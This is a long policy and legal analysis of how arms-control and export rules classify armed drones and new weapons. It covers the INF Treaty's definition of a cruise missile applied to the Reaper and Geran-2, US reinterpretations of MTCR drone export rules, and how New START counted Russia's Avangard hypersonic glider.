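The INF Treaty's rules on launchers are good evidence that its negotiators were not thinking of aircraft that use runways. Article II(4) defines a GLCM launcher as either a fixed launcher or a mobile "transporter-erector-launcher mechanism", in practice a large truck that carries, raises and fires a missile. A runway is not mobile, and it would be a strange example of a fixed launcher. Under Article VII(8), once a launcher had launched a particular type of GLCM, all launchers of its type counted as launchers of that missile, and the two sides had to destroy such launchers. If a runway could be a launcher, the United States would have had to destroy every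 runway of the same type as the one a Predator had used. The evidence is not conclusive, because a missile could be ground-launched without using anything that met the treaty's definition of a launcher.

The State Department's 1988 report to the Senate also helps. It defines a cruise missile as "a missile that is an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle". The words "a missile that is" are not in the treaty, and they show that American officials understood the definition to describe a kind of missile twelve years before anyone had a reason to exclude the Predator from it. But one branch of the American government wrote the report for another, and the Soviet Union had not agreed to its wording. The wording also leaves open whether a missile has to be one-way.

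Two further provisions fit a one-way vehicle much better than a reusable one. The range rule measures a cruise missile's flight path "from the point of launch to the point of impact", but a Reaper on a normal flight has no point of impact. Article X(5) let each side eliminate up to 100 of its intermediate-range missiles in the first six months by launching them. The treaty's term "intermediate-range missile" covered both ballistic missiles and GLCMs. Launching these missiles eliminated them only because they did not come back.

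Some American arguments were weaker. Thomas Moore, a former Senate staff member who answered the Russian statement for Arms Control Wonk, objected that Russia had not named a specific drone or given evidence that any had been tested or deployed to deliver weapons. But by 2014 the United States had been firing Hellfire missiles from drones for thirteen years, and under the type rule a single test was enough.

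### The notes of 12 May 1988

While the Senate was considering the treaty in 1988, senators wanted to know whether the ban would cover a missile that carried a new kind of weapon instead of an ordinary warhead. This was unclear because the treaty used the phrase "weapon-delivery vehicle" without defining "weapon". The American secretary of state and the Soviet foreign minister discussed the problem in April, and on 12 May the two governments exchanged diplomatic notes in Geneva to settle it.

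In notes that the U.S. Department of State published with the treaty, the governments agreed that the ban applied to missiles carrying weapons based on "either current or future technologies". A weapon-delivery vehicle was any ground-launched ballistic or cruise missile of the relevant range that either side had flight-tested or deployed "to carry or be used as a weapon". They defined a weapon as any warhead, mechanism or device designed to damage or destroy a target. The ban therefore covered missiles carrying lasers or other weapons that had not yet been built. They also agreed that the treaty did not cover vehicles that delivered no weapon.

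The Senate also required President Reagan to obtain Soviet agreement that the notes had the same force as the treaty. The two governments confirmed this in a further exchange at the end of May, days before the treaty took effect. The notes were therefore binding on both sides, unlike the State Department's explanation to the Senate.

In the notes, "future technologies" describes the weapons that missiles carry, so the phrase does not support the Russian reading, even though armed drones were a future technology in 1988. On vehicles, the governments said only that the treaty covered every missile of the banned ranges "as defined by the Treaty", whether it existed already or came later. A new vehicle was therefore covered if it met the treaty's definition of a missile, which the notes did not change.

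They do weaken Clarke's point about warheads. A Predator with no warhead of its own still carries Hellfires, which are plainly designed to destroy targets. If a Predator was a cruise missile at all, it was a weapon-delivery vehicle from its first armed test. The Aerospaceweb account has the same difficulty, because the reviewers could not easily have used "weapon-delivery vehicle" to exclude an aircraft whose whole purpose in the tests was to deliver a weapon. Clarke's argument about landing gear and returning to base was better, and it became the official American position.

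Nobody seems to have asked in the exchange whether a missile had to be one-way. The governments were worried about exotic warheads, and they solved that problem well. In the spring of 1988, they could easily have added a sentence excluding unmanned aircraft designed to land, since neither side had any to argue over.

### Four drones under the two readings

The two readings give the same answer for some drones and different answers for others. The table applies each reading to the Reaper and three other aircraft. The first is a reconnaissance drone of a type that has never carried weapons. The second is the Geran-2, the Russian-made version of Iran's Shahed-136, a propeller-driven one-way attack drone with an explosive charge in its body. The third is the American XQ-58A Valkyrie, a reusable jet-powered drone designed to carry weapons, which leaves the ground from a rail and lands by parachute.

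| Drone | How it takes off and ends its flight | Banned if any unmanned winged vehicle can be a missile (Russian reading)? | Banned if a missile must be one-way (American reading)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | Runway, lands | Yes, if its range is no more than 5,500 km | No |
| Unarmed reconnaissance drone | Runway, lands | No, because it delivers no weapon | No |
| Geran-2/Shahed-136 | Launch rack, destroys itself on the target | Yes | Yes |
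| XQ-58A | Rail, lands by parachute | Yes, if tested or deployed with weapons and its range is no more than 5,500 km | No, though the argument about launchers no longer helps |

On both readings, an unarmed drone stays outside the ban only as long as no drone of its type is armed. The Air Force owned 16 Predators in 2000, all built for reconnaissance. On the Russian reading, once one of them fired a missile in flight, every Predator of that type became a banned missile. The United States might have replied that the strengthened wings made the armed version a new type, but it would then have needed to show that the other side's inspectors could tell the two apart.

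The American case for the XQ-58A depends entirely on the argument that the drone is not a "missile." It does not need a runway, and a rail fixed to the ground looks much like a fixed launcher. The drone resembles a cruise missile in almost every respect except that it is meant to be recovered. If the United States had tested a weapon on it while the treaty was in force, Russia would have had a much stronger complaint than the one it made about Predators.

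The Geran-2 is a cruise missile on either reading. It is unmanned and self-propelled, gets lift from its wings and launches from the ground. It also has a point of impact, and most estimates put its range well above 500 kilometres. The 1988 notes clearly cover it, since its owner deploys it to "be used as a weapon". People call it a drone because it is cheap and slow and has a propeller, but the treaty did not define cruise missiles by price or speed.

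One-way drones of this kind were less of a surprise than the armed Predator. At an air show in 1988, the year the treaty took effect, the company that later built the Predator displayed what the National Security Archive calls a "kamikaze drone". Its backers described it as a "poor man's cruise missile" and hoped it would help NATO stop a Soviet invasion. They had already named it Predator, but the company abandoned it before turning to aircraft that could return. If the company had developed it with a range of more than 500 kilometres, the treaty would have banned it under both the American and the Russian readings.

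Russia began firing Geran-2s at Ukraine in the autumn of 2022, three years after the treaty had ended, so the treaty's consultative commission never had to consider them. Russia and Ukraine, both former parties, have since built long-range attack drones in large numbers. If the treaty had still applied, neither could have defended those drones by citing the American exemption for reusable aircraft. The 1987 definition worked well for this class of weapon. It covered the drones under both rival interpretations, even though hardly anyone had such a cheap weapon in mind when the negotiators wrote it.

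### Which reading is stronger

Article 31 of the Vienna Convention starts from ordinary meaning, and English speakers do not ordinarily call an aircraft that lands after each flight a missile. The Russian text supports the same reading, because the Russian term for a cruise missile, *krylataya raketa*, literally means "winged rocket". But a special meaning prevails if the parties intended one. Russia could argue that the treaty's definition of "cruise missile" gave the term a special meaning that replaced its everyday sense.

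The American reading has one large gap, the word missing from Article II(2), but the rest of the treaty gives it a fair amount of support. The treaty is about missiles from its title onwards, and Article II(5) and (6) treat GLCMs as a class of missile. More importantly, the provisions on impact and on elimination by launching make sense for a one-way vehicle but are odd for an aircraft that returns. Under the Russian reading, the only explanation for them is that the negotiators forgot about part of the class they had just defined.

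The treaty's purpose is less helpful in deciding whether it covered armed drones. Its preamble refers in general terms to reducing the risk of war and strengthening strategic stability. Ryan (2017), writing about what might replace the treaty, described its main goal as preventing a sudden regional nuclear war in Europe. A Predator cruising at 80 knots would need almost seven hours to cover 1,000 kilometres, so it is poorly suited to a surprise attack. The X-45A was a jet, however, and the American reading exempted it on the same day. A fast unmanned bomber with a nuclear weapon could threaten European cities in much the way the treaty was meant to prevent, yet under that reading it would be legal as long as it had wheels and was meant to return. Ryan wanted a new treaty to limit payloads instead of delivery systems, which would remove the need to decide whether a drone was a missile.

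The parties' later practice does not settle whether the treaty covered armed drones. The United States flew them openly for eighteen years, but under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, practice counts only if it shows that the parties agree, and Russia had objected from the beginning. Russia's objection would have been weaker if it was also deploying armed drones of the same range. The State Department hinted at this in 2017, but it mentioned only development, not deployment, and gave no ranges.

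For the Predator and the Reaper, the American reading is moderately stronger. It explains more of the treaty and matches how American officials described the definition in 1988. However, the Russian reading follows the definition exactly as written, and the State Department's own general counsel adopted it in 2000. A tribunal that found the text ambiguous could have consulted the negotiating record under Article 32, but neither government quoted that record in its public statements on drones.

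The two governments could have settled the question without an amendment by issuing an agreed statement that an unmanned aircraft designed to land and fly again was not a cruise missile. Russia, which was developing its own armed drones, would also have benefited from the exemption. But the statement would have needed careful wording, because "one-way" can describe how an aircraft is built or how it is used. An air force can fly a Reaper into its target, and an engineer can fit a cruise missile with a parachute so that it can be recovered after training. Some attack drones destroy themselves if they find a target and land if they do not, so whether a flight is one-way is not known until it ends.

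## Drones under missile-export rules

The United States restricted exports of the Reaper drone under rules written for missiles, while telling Russia that the Reaper was not a missile. The rules are those of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), in which 35 governments limit exports of missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Seven governments announced the regime in April 1987, eight months before the INF Treaty was signed. Since 2020 the United States has twice decided, without the other members' agreement, to apply the rules more leniently to drones.

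### 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres

The MTCR is a political arrangement, not a treaty. Its members promise to follow common guidelines and to control the items in a shared annex, and each does so through its own export laws. No outside body enforces the promise. The guidelines leave the decision on any sale to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government.

The annex has two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aerial vehicles that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with their major subsystems and the factories that make them. Members apply a "strong presumption to deny" exports of these items, whatever their intended use. They may approve an export "only on rare occasions", after the buyer's government has given binding assurances about how the item will be used, and they may not export the factories at all. Category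 II includes drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres but carry less than 500 kilograms, and members judge those exports case by case.

The range and payload thresholds in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) came from a Pentagon working group that met in June 1983, according to a history of the negotiations quoted in Tom Karako's CSIS paper *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*. A staff member at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear power was likely to develop would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. The group based the range on Korea, the smallest theatre where it expected such missiles to spread. A missile kept well behind the front there needed a range of about 300 kilometres to hit targets far beyond it.

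### How large drones came under the rule

The INF Treaty's definition may have covered armed drones, but it didn't mention them. The MTCR annex explicitly lists target and reconnaissance drones alongside cruise missiles, since anything that flies without a crew and can lift a crude atomic bomb could deliver one. The annex became too broad later, when armed forces began to want large drones for surveillance and conventional strikes. These drones easily met the 1987 threshold. The Reaper can carry more than three times the 500-kilogram payload in that threshold. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an American air-power think tank, notes that the regime measures range one way, so it makes no difference that a Reaper normally flies home.

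An unarmed drone can fall into Category I. For example, the Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, is subject to the same presumption of denial as a ballistic missile. The guidelines exempt manned aircraft, so the presumption does not apply to a crewed bomber. In September 2026 the State Department approved a possible sale of F-35 fighters to Saudi Arabia, as Reuters' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports. The presumption never applied to the F-35, although it is much faster than a Reaper and can carry a heavier load.

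For years the presumption of denial kept most foreign buyers from getting the biggest American drones. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) lists France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, all members of the regime, as recipients of American Category I drones. Washington turned down Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Kimball (2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). China, which is not a member but agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines, then sold drones to five traditional American partners: those two countries, Jordan, Egypt and Iraq (Dent and Rumley 2025, *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality*).

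### The 2020 decision

The United States first tried to change the rule with the other members' consent. It circulated a paper in 2017 and formally proposed in March 2018 to move drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour into Category II, where they would get lighter treatment. Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state who led the effort, described the proposal in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford 2020), where UAS stands for unmanned aerial systems. Cruise missiles would not get the lighter treatment, however slow they were. The proposal therefore needed a definition of "cruise missile" as well as a method for measuring a drone's speed.

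American officials argued for the change at two plenary meetings and five meetings of technical experts, and revised their proposal several times. But the regime works by consensus. Ford blamed "foot-dragging by some" and, though he named none of the members, which include Russia, remarked that a single "bellicose geopolitical revisionist" could block a reform forever.

On 24 July 2020 the White House announced that the United States would use its "national discretion" to treat these slower drones as Category II anyway. The government said it would consider the presumption of denial overcome for them, without changing the annex. It promised to keep reviewing each sale and continued to bar exports of drone factories.

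Ford defended this as a faithful reading of the guidelines. He wrote that evidence can overcome a presumption, as it can overcome the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. He argued that other members had come to treat the presumption as a flat prohibition, which the text did not support.

Ford was right that the guidelines allow exceptions, but his comparison with a trial fits the policy poorly. A court presumes each defendant innocent and hears the evidence in each case, whereas the United States decided in advance that the guidelines' presumption would fail for a whole class of aircraft. That decision is hard to reconcile with the guidelines' phrase "only on rare occasions", which Ford's argument about presumptions does not address.

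The speed limit was also a rough guide to danger. A slow aircraft is a poorer way to deliver a nuclear weapon because air defences have more time to stop it, but the Congressional Research Service called the speed test's likely effect on the spread of such weapons unclear. Speed matters less for spraying chemical or biological agents, which the regime has covered since 1993.

The policy had little practical effect at first. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)* (2021), a Commerce Department regulation, applied it to civil drones. The regulation predicted only twenty extra licence applications a year, because American firms made few commercial drones that large. The State Department handled military drones, and Karako complains that its nonproliferation offices wrote procedures that added delays and conditions.

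### The 2025 decision

The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy and added another in January 2025. The new policy gave officials more freedom to approve Category I exports, including missiles as well as drones, to certain partners case by case, but it kept the presumption of denial. In March 2025 the United States approved the sale of eight MQ-9Bs, a newer model of the Reaper, to Qatar.

On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review requests for drones "similar to how it reviews requests to export manned fighter aircraft". *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes the statement and a note the department had sent to congressional committees twelve days earlier. In the note, officials argued that export controls had to keep pace with technology now that unmanned systems were common on the battlefield, and they expected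 the change to open new markets. The department still described the MTCR as "an important component" of national security policy.

In 2020 the US government singled out a group of less dangerous drones within the missile category. In 2025 it compared drones with fighter jets instead, and its announcement did not repeat the speed limit. Stone and Catchpole (2025), in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*, reported for Reuters that drones would now be handled like F-16s, clearing the way for a Saudi request for more than 100 MQ-9s. Dent and Rumley, who supported the change, noted that the government had not made clear which drones it would sell or to whom.

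The 2025 US policy treats the Reaper as a manned aircraft, which no ordinary reading of the guidelines supports. The policy is therefore not an interpretation of a treaty's words, as described in Article 31 of the Vienna Convention. The United States could adopt it because the regime leaves each sale to the exporting government. It must still reconcile the policy with its promise to approve Category I exports only rarely, which would be difficult if one buyer ordered 100 drones.

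### What followed in 2026

The Commerce Department spent much of 2026 loosening controls on civil drones. Its January rule, *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), let companies sell drones that fly for less than an hour to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, another export-control group, without a licence. Companies could also send certain long-range cargo and crop-spraying drones to close allies without an individual licence. The second exemption excluded any drone able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, a limit still based on the Pentagon's 1983 numbers.

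A final rule in August went further, raising the threshold for national-security controls to three hours of flight time, according to the trade publication CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026). It also changed how exporters recognise a military drone that is not already on the State Department's munitions list. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the main question is now whether somebody designed or modified the drone for military use, for example by adding a feature that civil customers would not normally need. Range and flight time alone no longer decide the matter. This moves some way towards the purpose-based definitions that Robinson and Meselson favoured, although the test depends on how the drone was built rather than what the buyer intends.

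China revised its controls two months later. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) reported in October that the new rules would take effect on 18 November and ease exports of some products that had become common in civilian use. Both governments could update these thresholds within months because they were changing national rules. The shared threshold of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres can change only if all 35 members consent, and it has stayed in place despite more than two years of American efforts to soften it.

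### Would rivals sell the drones anyway?

One argument for reinterpretation is that the working group chose the threshold to stop new nuclear powers from acquiring missiles, and buyers do not acquire Reaper drones mainly to deliver nuclear bombs. Some experts have worried for at least 25 years that a buyer might convert a drone into a cruise missile, but RAND, an American research organisation, played down that risk in reports in 2014 and 2018.

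Ford added that the restriction gave the market to less scrupulous sellers. The United States limits the resale and use of drones it sells, and checks what buyers do with them. A buyer that goes to China instead gets a similar drone with fewer conditions, and the United States loses the influence it would have had from maintaining the drone. On this argument, refusing to sell has not kept large drones out of the Middle East and has weakened control over how their owners use them.

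The Chinese sales support this point much better than the Turkish ones that advocates also cite. Karako writes that Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktar drones rather than American ones in February 2022 because of MTCR restrictions. But Turkey is also a member of the regime, and the Bayraktar TB2 used in Ukraine carries about 150 kilograms, far below the Category I threshold. American companies could have sold a drone of that size without facing the presumption of denial. Kimball quotes a similar objection from 2020 by Rachel Stohl, an arms-trade expert at the Stimson Center. She argued that buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones, which Category I does not cover, so the new policy would win the United States little business.

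Later figures fit her view. Udinmwen (2026), in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia*, reports data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in which the United States and Iran account for 86 per cent of military drone exports. As late as September 2025, the United States was withholding its large drones from Ukraine because it feared Russia would capture the technology. Most of the exported American drones were therefore probably small enough to fall outside Category I.

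### One member rewriting a shared rule

Stohl's larger objection was that the decision allowed other countries to ignore international restraints. The regime depends on each government refusing sales that would profit its own companies, in the belief that the others will do the same. Once the United States has made an exception for the drones it most wants to sell, another member can use its national discretion to make an exception for something else. The White House invited the other members to adopt the American standard, but it could not prevent them from making further exceptions.

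Senator Bob Menendez worried instead that the decision would put deadly weapons in the hands of governments that abuse human rights. The category's presumption of denial had blocked drone sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates while they were bombing Yemen, although the category was never meant to keep weapons from such governments.

In February 2018, Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned that if members relaxed the rule for drones because armies now used them in ordinary warfare, somebody could make the same argument for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. Karako makes that argument in his response to the 2025 decision. He calls the change "wholly insufficient" and wants the United States to replace the presumption of denial with a presumption of approval for close allies, for missiles as well as drones. A bill in Congress would remove the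 presumption of denial for NATO members and other allies.

Karako does not speak for the government, and the 2025 policy covered only drones. But Biden's change in January had already made it easier to export missiles to some partners, so Van Diepen's warning looks better founded than it did in 2018. The evidence that other countries have copied the United States is weaker. China was exporting large drones well before 2020, so its sales cannot count as imitation. The evidence would be clearer if a member such as Russia cited the American decisions to justify an export that it would once have refused.

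### The same aircraft in two disputes

The INF dispute and the MTCR debate both concerned whether a large drone should be classed with missiles or with aircraft. For a long time, the United States told Russia that such drones were not missiles while restricting its own exports of them under missile-export rules. The two positions were compatible because the MTCR category covers unmanned vehicles in general, not only missiles. The 2025 decision brought American export policy closer to the position American diplomats had taken with Russia since 2001.

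If Russia's reading of the INF Treaty was correct, the United States was violating a binding ban by possessing armed drones. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a political commitment, so a member that disliked the American export policy could complain of a broken promise but had no treaty obligation to invoke. The United States could therefore act alone more easily, and a later president could reverse the policy just as easily.

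The Geran-2 attack drone shows how a weapon's legal treatment depends on which feature drafters use to define it. The INF Treaty would have banned it under either reading, whatever its payload. But its warhead weighs roughly 50 kilograms, so the MTCR puts it in Category II, which is less restricted than the category that covers an unarmed Global Hawk. The 500-kilogram payload threshold made sense for a crude atomic bomb, but it is too high for anyone who hopes to limit the long-range drones that Russia now fires at Ukrainian cities.

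## How New START counted the Avangard glider

The missile-export rules classify a weapon by how much it can carry and how far. New START classified a long-range missile by its rocket stages, so a missile with a new payload stayed in its old category. Russia's Avangard is such a missile, with a new hypersonic glider on a Soviet-era rocket. In 2019, before putting the first two into service, Russia accepted that they would count under the treaty. The inspection rules suited the Avangard less well because negotiators had written them for cone-shaped warheads.

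### A new glider on an old missile

Avangard's rocket is the UR-100NUTTH, an ICBM that NATO calls the SS-19 and that originally carried six warheads. The rocket carries a hypersonic glide vehicle, an unpowered craft that glides and manoeuvres through the atmosphere after a rocket boosts it to more than five times the speed of sound. Russia began testing the weapon in 2004. TASS's *Avangard missile demonstration to US part of process to include it in New START* (2019) gives the glider's speed as more than 20 times the speed of sound. Dahlgren (2019), in *Russia Shows Avangard Hypersonic Weapon to United States*, puts its range at over 6,000 kilometres.

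After an ordinary warhead separates from its rocket, it rises far into space and then curves down to its target under gravity, much like a thrown stone. Some warheads, called manoeuvring reentry vehicles and first developed in the 1960s, can steer, but only after they are back in the atmosphere, typically in the last few minutes of flight (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race*, 2021).

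A glider leaves the ballistic path much earlier. It follows a flatter trajectory, either re-entering the atmosphere quickly or never leaving it, and then glides unpowered to the target (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). In February 2011 the White House told Congress that the gliders the United States was then developing would typically peak below 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres), while long-range ballistic missiles climb to between 800 and 1,600 nautical miles (about 1,500 to 3,000 kilometres), according to Collina, in *U.S. Alters Non-Nuclear Prompt-Strike Plan*. A glider is harder to track and intercept, but The Moscow Times (2019) points out that air resistance and turns make it slower to reach the target than an ordinary ICBM warhead.

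Russia's safety warnings suggest that Avangard's glider may separate from its rocket early in the flight. In *Attempted test launch, probably of Avangard, from Dombarovskiy*, Podvig (2026) compared the areas that Russia closed for a launch planned for early September 2026 with those closed for earlier tests. He concluded that the first stage falls in the Tyumen region of western Siberia. He thought the second stage might release the glider and then land farther north, about 1,300 to 1,400 kilometres from the silo. If so, the rocket comes down within the first quarter of a 6,000-kilometre flight, and the glider travels the rest alone.

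### Why the missile and the glider both counted

The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains how the treaty's Protocol defined an ICBM. A ballistic missile was a weapon-delivery vehicle with "a ballistic trajectory over most of its flight path", and an ICBM was a land-based ballistic missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. Each deployed ICBM counted toward the treaty's limit on missiles and bombers, and its silo counted toward the limit on launchers.

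The treaty listed the SS-19, under its Russian designation RS-18, among the existing types of ICBM. A missile became a new type only if it differed from every type already declared in at least one of these respects:

- the number of stages
- the type of propellant in any stage
- the length of the first stage, or of the whole missile without its front section, by more than three per cent
- the diameter of the first stage, by more than three per cent

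The negotiators chose three per cent because it matched the error they allowed inspectors when measuring a missile. The list leaves out the payload, and the rule on length excludes the front section, where the warheads sit. Russia could therefore replace an SS-19's six warheads with one glider, and the missile would still count as an SS-19.

The treaty also recognised variants within a type. Variants had to differ in ways that the other country could observe by satellite or, if satellite images were inconclusive, during an inspection. A missile declared as a variant remained subject to the limits, and its owner had to exhibit it to the other side.

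New START limited warheads separately from missiles and counted one warhead for each reentry vehicle, so the glider itself had to meet the definition of a reentry vehicle to count. Vaddi, the former treaty official, argued that it did, despite its unusual flight. The treaty's definition supports him because it does not mention shape, steering or flight path. It requires only that the object be able to survive reentry, so a glider that barely left the atmosphere would still qualify.

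### A "ballistic" missile that mostly glides

The phrase "over most of its flight path" remains a difficulty. An SS-19 with ordinary warheads easily meets that test, but one with a glider probably fails it if the glider's path counts as part of the missile's. Tracy (2020), in *Fitting Hypersonic Weapons into the Nuclear Arms Control Regime*, concluded that the treaty's wording did not cover gliders and that the treaty limited Avangard only in practice, because of the rocket it used.

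Russia had once taken a similar position. In January 2019 its government wrote to members of the US Congress that new Russian weapons without ballistic trajectories "have nothing to do with the strategic offensive arms categories covered by the Treaty". The War Zone's *U.S. Inspectors Have Examined Russia's Imminently Operational Hypersonic Missile* (2019) quotes the letter but warns that the translation may have been inaccurate.

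The best explanation for why New START counted an SS-19 carrying the Avangard is that the treaty classified missiles by type, not by how each one would fly. Article III named the SS-19 as a type of ICBM, and its counting rules treated any assembled missile of a given type as an ICBM of that type, whatever its payload. A type stopped being subject to the treaty only when its owner had eliminated or converted every launcher for it. If changing the payload had been enough, Russia could have removed an SS-19 from the limits without touching its silo, and American inspectors could not have been sure of the missile's status until it flew.

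A strict reader could object that the negotiators wrote a type rule into only one half of the definition. A missile was a weapon-delivery vehicle if any missile of its type had been tested or deployed as a weapon, but the words about trajectory include no similar rule. The objection has some force, though the Vienna Convention requires terms to be read in their context, and the list of existing types is strong contextual evidence against it.

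A lawyer might also argue that the SS-19 still meets the definition because the missile itself flies ballistically, with its spent stages falling back to earth under gravity. But New START measured a ballistic missile's range to the point where its reentry vehicle lands, so it is hard to argue that the flight path ends sooner.

Classification by type would not have covered a rocket built only for gliders, because no missile of that type would ever have flown a mostly ballistic path, and the type would not have been on the list of existing ICBMs. The definition would clearly have been under-inclusive, since it would have left out a weapon that could deliver a nuclear warhead between continents.

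The negotiators knew about gliders when they left this gap. START I used the same definition of a ballistic missile in 1991. An agreed statement to that treaty excluded missiles with gliding payloads from a separate category, air-launched ballistic missiles, and the American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* gives "boost-glide vehicles" as the example. By 2010 the United States was developing long-range gliders with conventional warheads and did not want New START to limit them. James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate that year that the United States would not count such weapons under the treaty if they flew non-ballistic paths and were not associated with ICBMs or submarine-launched missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ballistic, Yes, Non-Ballistic, No*. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, called the American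 interpretation unacceptable.

The two governments' concerns later reversed. Russia fielded a long-range glider first, and by 2020 the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, wanted arms control to cover it. But the earlier American position had never exempted a weapon like Avangard. Under the White House's 2011 report, as Collina describes it, a conventional weapon was exempt if it both used no treaty-limited missile and did not fly ballistically for most of its path. Avangard did not fly ballistically for most of its path, but it used a treaty-limited missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* described the exemption more broadly, as covering warheads on boost-glide systems in general, but it was discussing American plans for conventional weapons.

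### The showing of November 2019

Several months before Avangard entered service, Russian officials publicly accepted that it counted under the treaty. In July 2019 Lieutenant-General Viktor Poznikhir of the General Staff told a committee of the Russian parliament that all the treaty's procedures would apply because the system used an ICBM. On 1 November Vladimir Leontiev of the Foreign Ministry called the glider "an optional warhead" for a missile that the treaty already covered. Vaddi had reported in August that an American official described the glider and missile together as an existing type of ICBM.

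From 24 to 26 November, Russia showed Avangard to American inspectors on Russian territory. The Russian Defence Ministry said it did so under the treaty, to keep the treaty viable and effective. The War Zone thought the inspectors probably did not see a launch, since Russia would normally have had to warn pilots to keep clear. The Pentagon and the State Department did not respond to TASS's requests for comment.

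Pavel Podvig, an analyst who runs the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, at first thought Russia had exhibited Avangard as a gesture of goodwill. In his view, the treaty treated the weapon as just an SS-19 with a different payload, so it counted under the treaty, but Russia had no duty to exhibit it. He expected Avangard to cause one small change in the data that the two countries exchanged. Russia was putting the missiles into silos that had held the larger SS-18, so those silos would now be listed under the SS-19.

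Podvig then added an update with a different explanation. Russia appeared to have declared Avangard, or at least its silo, a variant of the SS-19. In that case, the Protocol required Russia to hold an exhibition to demonstrate the variant's distinguishing features and confirm its technical characteristics.

The ministry's announcement fits both explanations. Its wording about viability closely follows Article VIII of New START, which required a country to take measures to ensure the treaty's "viability and effectiveness" if it decided that its own actions might create an ambiguous situation. If Russia held the showing on that basis, it had to do so only because it had itself judged the situation ambiguous. Outsiders could not easily check which explanation was right, because the treaty barred the United States from publishing detailed Russian data without Russia's agreement.

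The difference affects the case for exact definitions. If Podvig's first explanation was right, the missile counted under the treaty's definitions, but the United States had no right to see what was new about it and depended on Russian goodwill. If Russia instead declared a variant, a routine procedure written in 2010 for modified missiles let American inspectors see a hypersonic glider within weeks of its deployment.

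### One large object under a cover

To check the number of warheads on a deployed missile, inspectors counted the reentry vehicles in its front section and compared the total with the declared number. The missile's owner could cover the reentry vehicles to keep their design secret, provided that inspectors could still count them. The negotiators expected covers with a separate cone for each reentry vehicle, so an inspector would see six cones on an ordinary SS-19 with a full load.

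Podvig noticed that this procedure worked poorly for Avangard. He assumed that Russia had declared one warhead and shown the inspectors one large object under a soft cover. But he was sure that a cover big enough for the glider could hide more than one ordinary warhead, though he doubted that all six would fit. The negotiators had built the assumption that a warhead was a cone of a certain size into the covers, but not into the definition of a reentry vehicle. The glider therefore met the definition, but inspectors could not use their usual counting method to confirm that there was only one warhead.

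Russia could have solved the problem by removing the cover, but that would have revealed the shape of one of its most secret weapons. The Moscow Times supposed that Russia must have found some way to show that there was only one warhead without revealing too much about the glider. This is the conflict between detection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman described. Covers had also caused trouble in 1995, when Russia came close to filing a formal complaint about the hard covers that the US Navy used on its missiles.

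Another possibility was to measure radiation through the cover. New START inspectors carried radiation detectors, but they could use them only to confirm that objects the owner had declared non-nuclear, such as decoys and ballast, were not hidden nuclear warheads. The treaty did not let them take readings from a declared warhead to check whether another was beside it. Such a check would also have missed conventional warheads, which New START counted the same way as nuclear ones.

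The INF Treaty had a procedure much closer to what Avangard required. In 1989, a year after it took effect, the two governments added a radiation measurement to confirm that a missile carried no more than one warhead. The measurement could help inspectors distinguish a permitted single-warhead missile from the banned SS-20, which carried three.

Podvig thought inspectors could not apply the 1989 procedure directly to Avangard because it relied on benchmark measurements. They would first have needed Russia to agree to provide a reading from a glider known to hold one warhead. He considered this technically possible but saw little chance of agreement in 2019. The 1989 addition shows that Washington and Moscow could repair an inspection rule while a treaty was in force, without changing its definitions. They agreed to it when relations between them were improving quickly.

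### Six warheads or one

The cover problem would not have arisen under START I, because inspectors did not need to know how many warheads a particular SS-19 carried. The treaty's text, reproduced by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor, counted each existing missile type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, taken from an agreed database. The number for the SS-19 was six, so one fitted with a glider would have counted as six warheads even if everyone agreed that it carried only one.

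Russia had accepted this kind of overcounting before. It had 30 SS-18 missiles that carried one warhead each, and START I counted each missile as carrying ten. The table compares the two treaties' rules for these missiles and for Avangard.

| Missiles | Warheads counted under START I | Warheads counted under New START |
|---|---|---|
| One SS-19 with six ordinary warheads | 6 | 6 |
| One SS-19 with an Avangard glider | 6 | 1 |
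| Twelve SS-19s with Avangard gliders | 72 | 12 |
| Thirty SS-18s with one warhead each | 300 | 30 |

New START's rule gave a more accurate picture of both countries' forces, but it depended on inspectors being able to look at a missile and count its warheads. START I's rule was often wrong about a particular missile, but it could cover a new kind of payload without any change to the inspections. Negotiators who expect unfamiliar weapons have some reason to prefer START I's cruder method. Under that method, Russia would have had to give up 60 other warheads to make room for twelve gliders.

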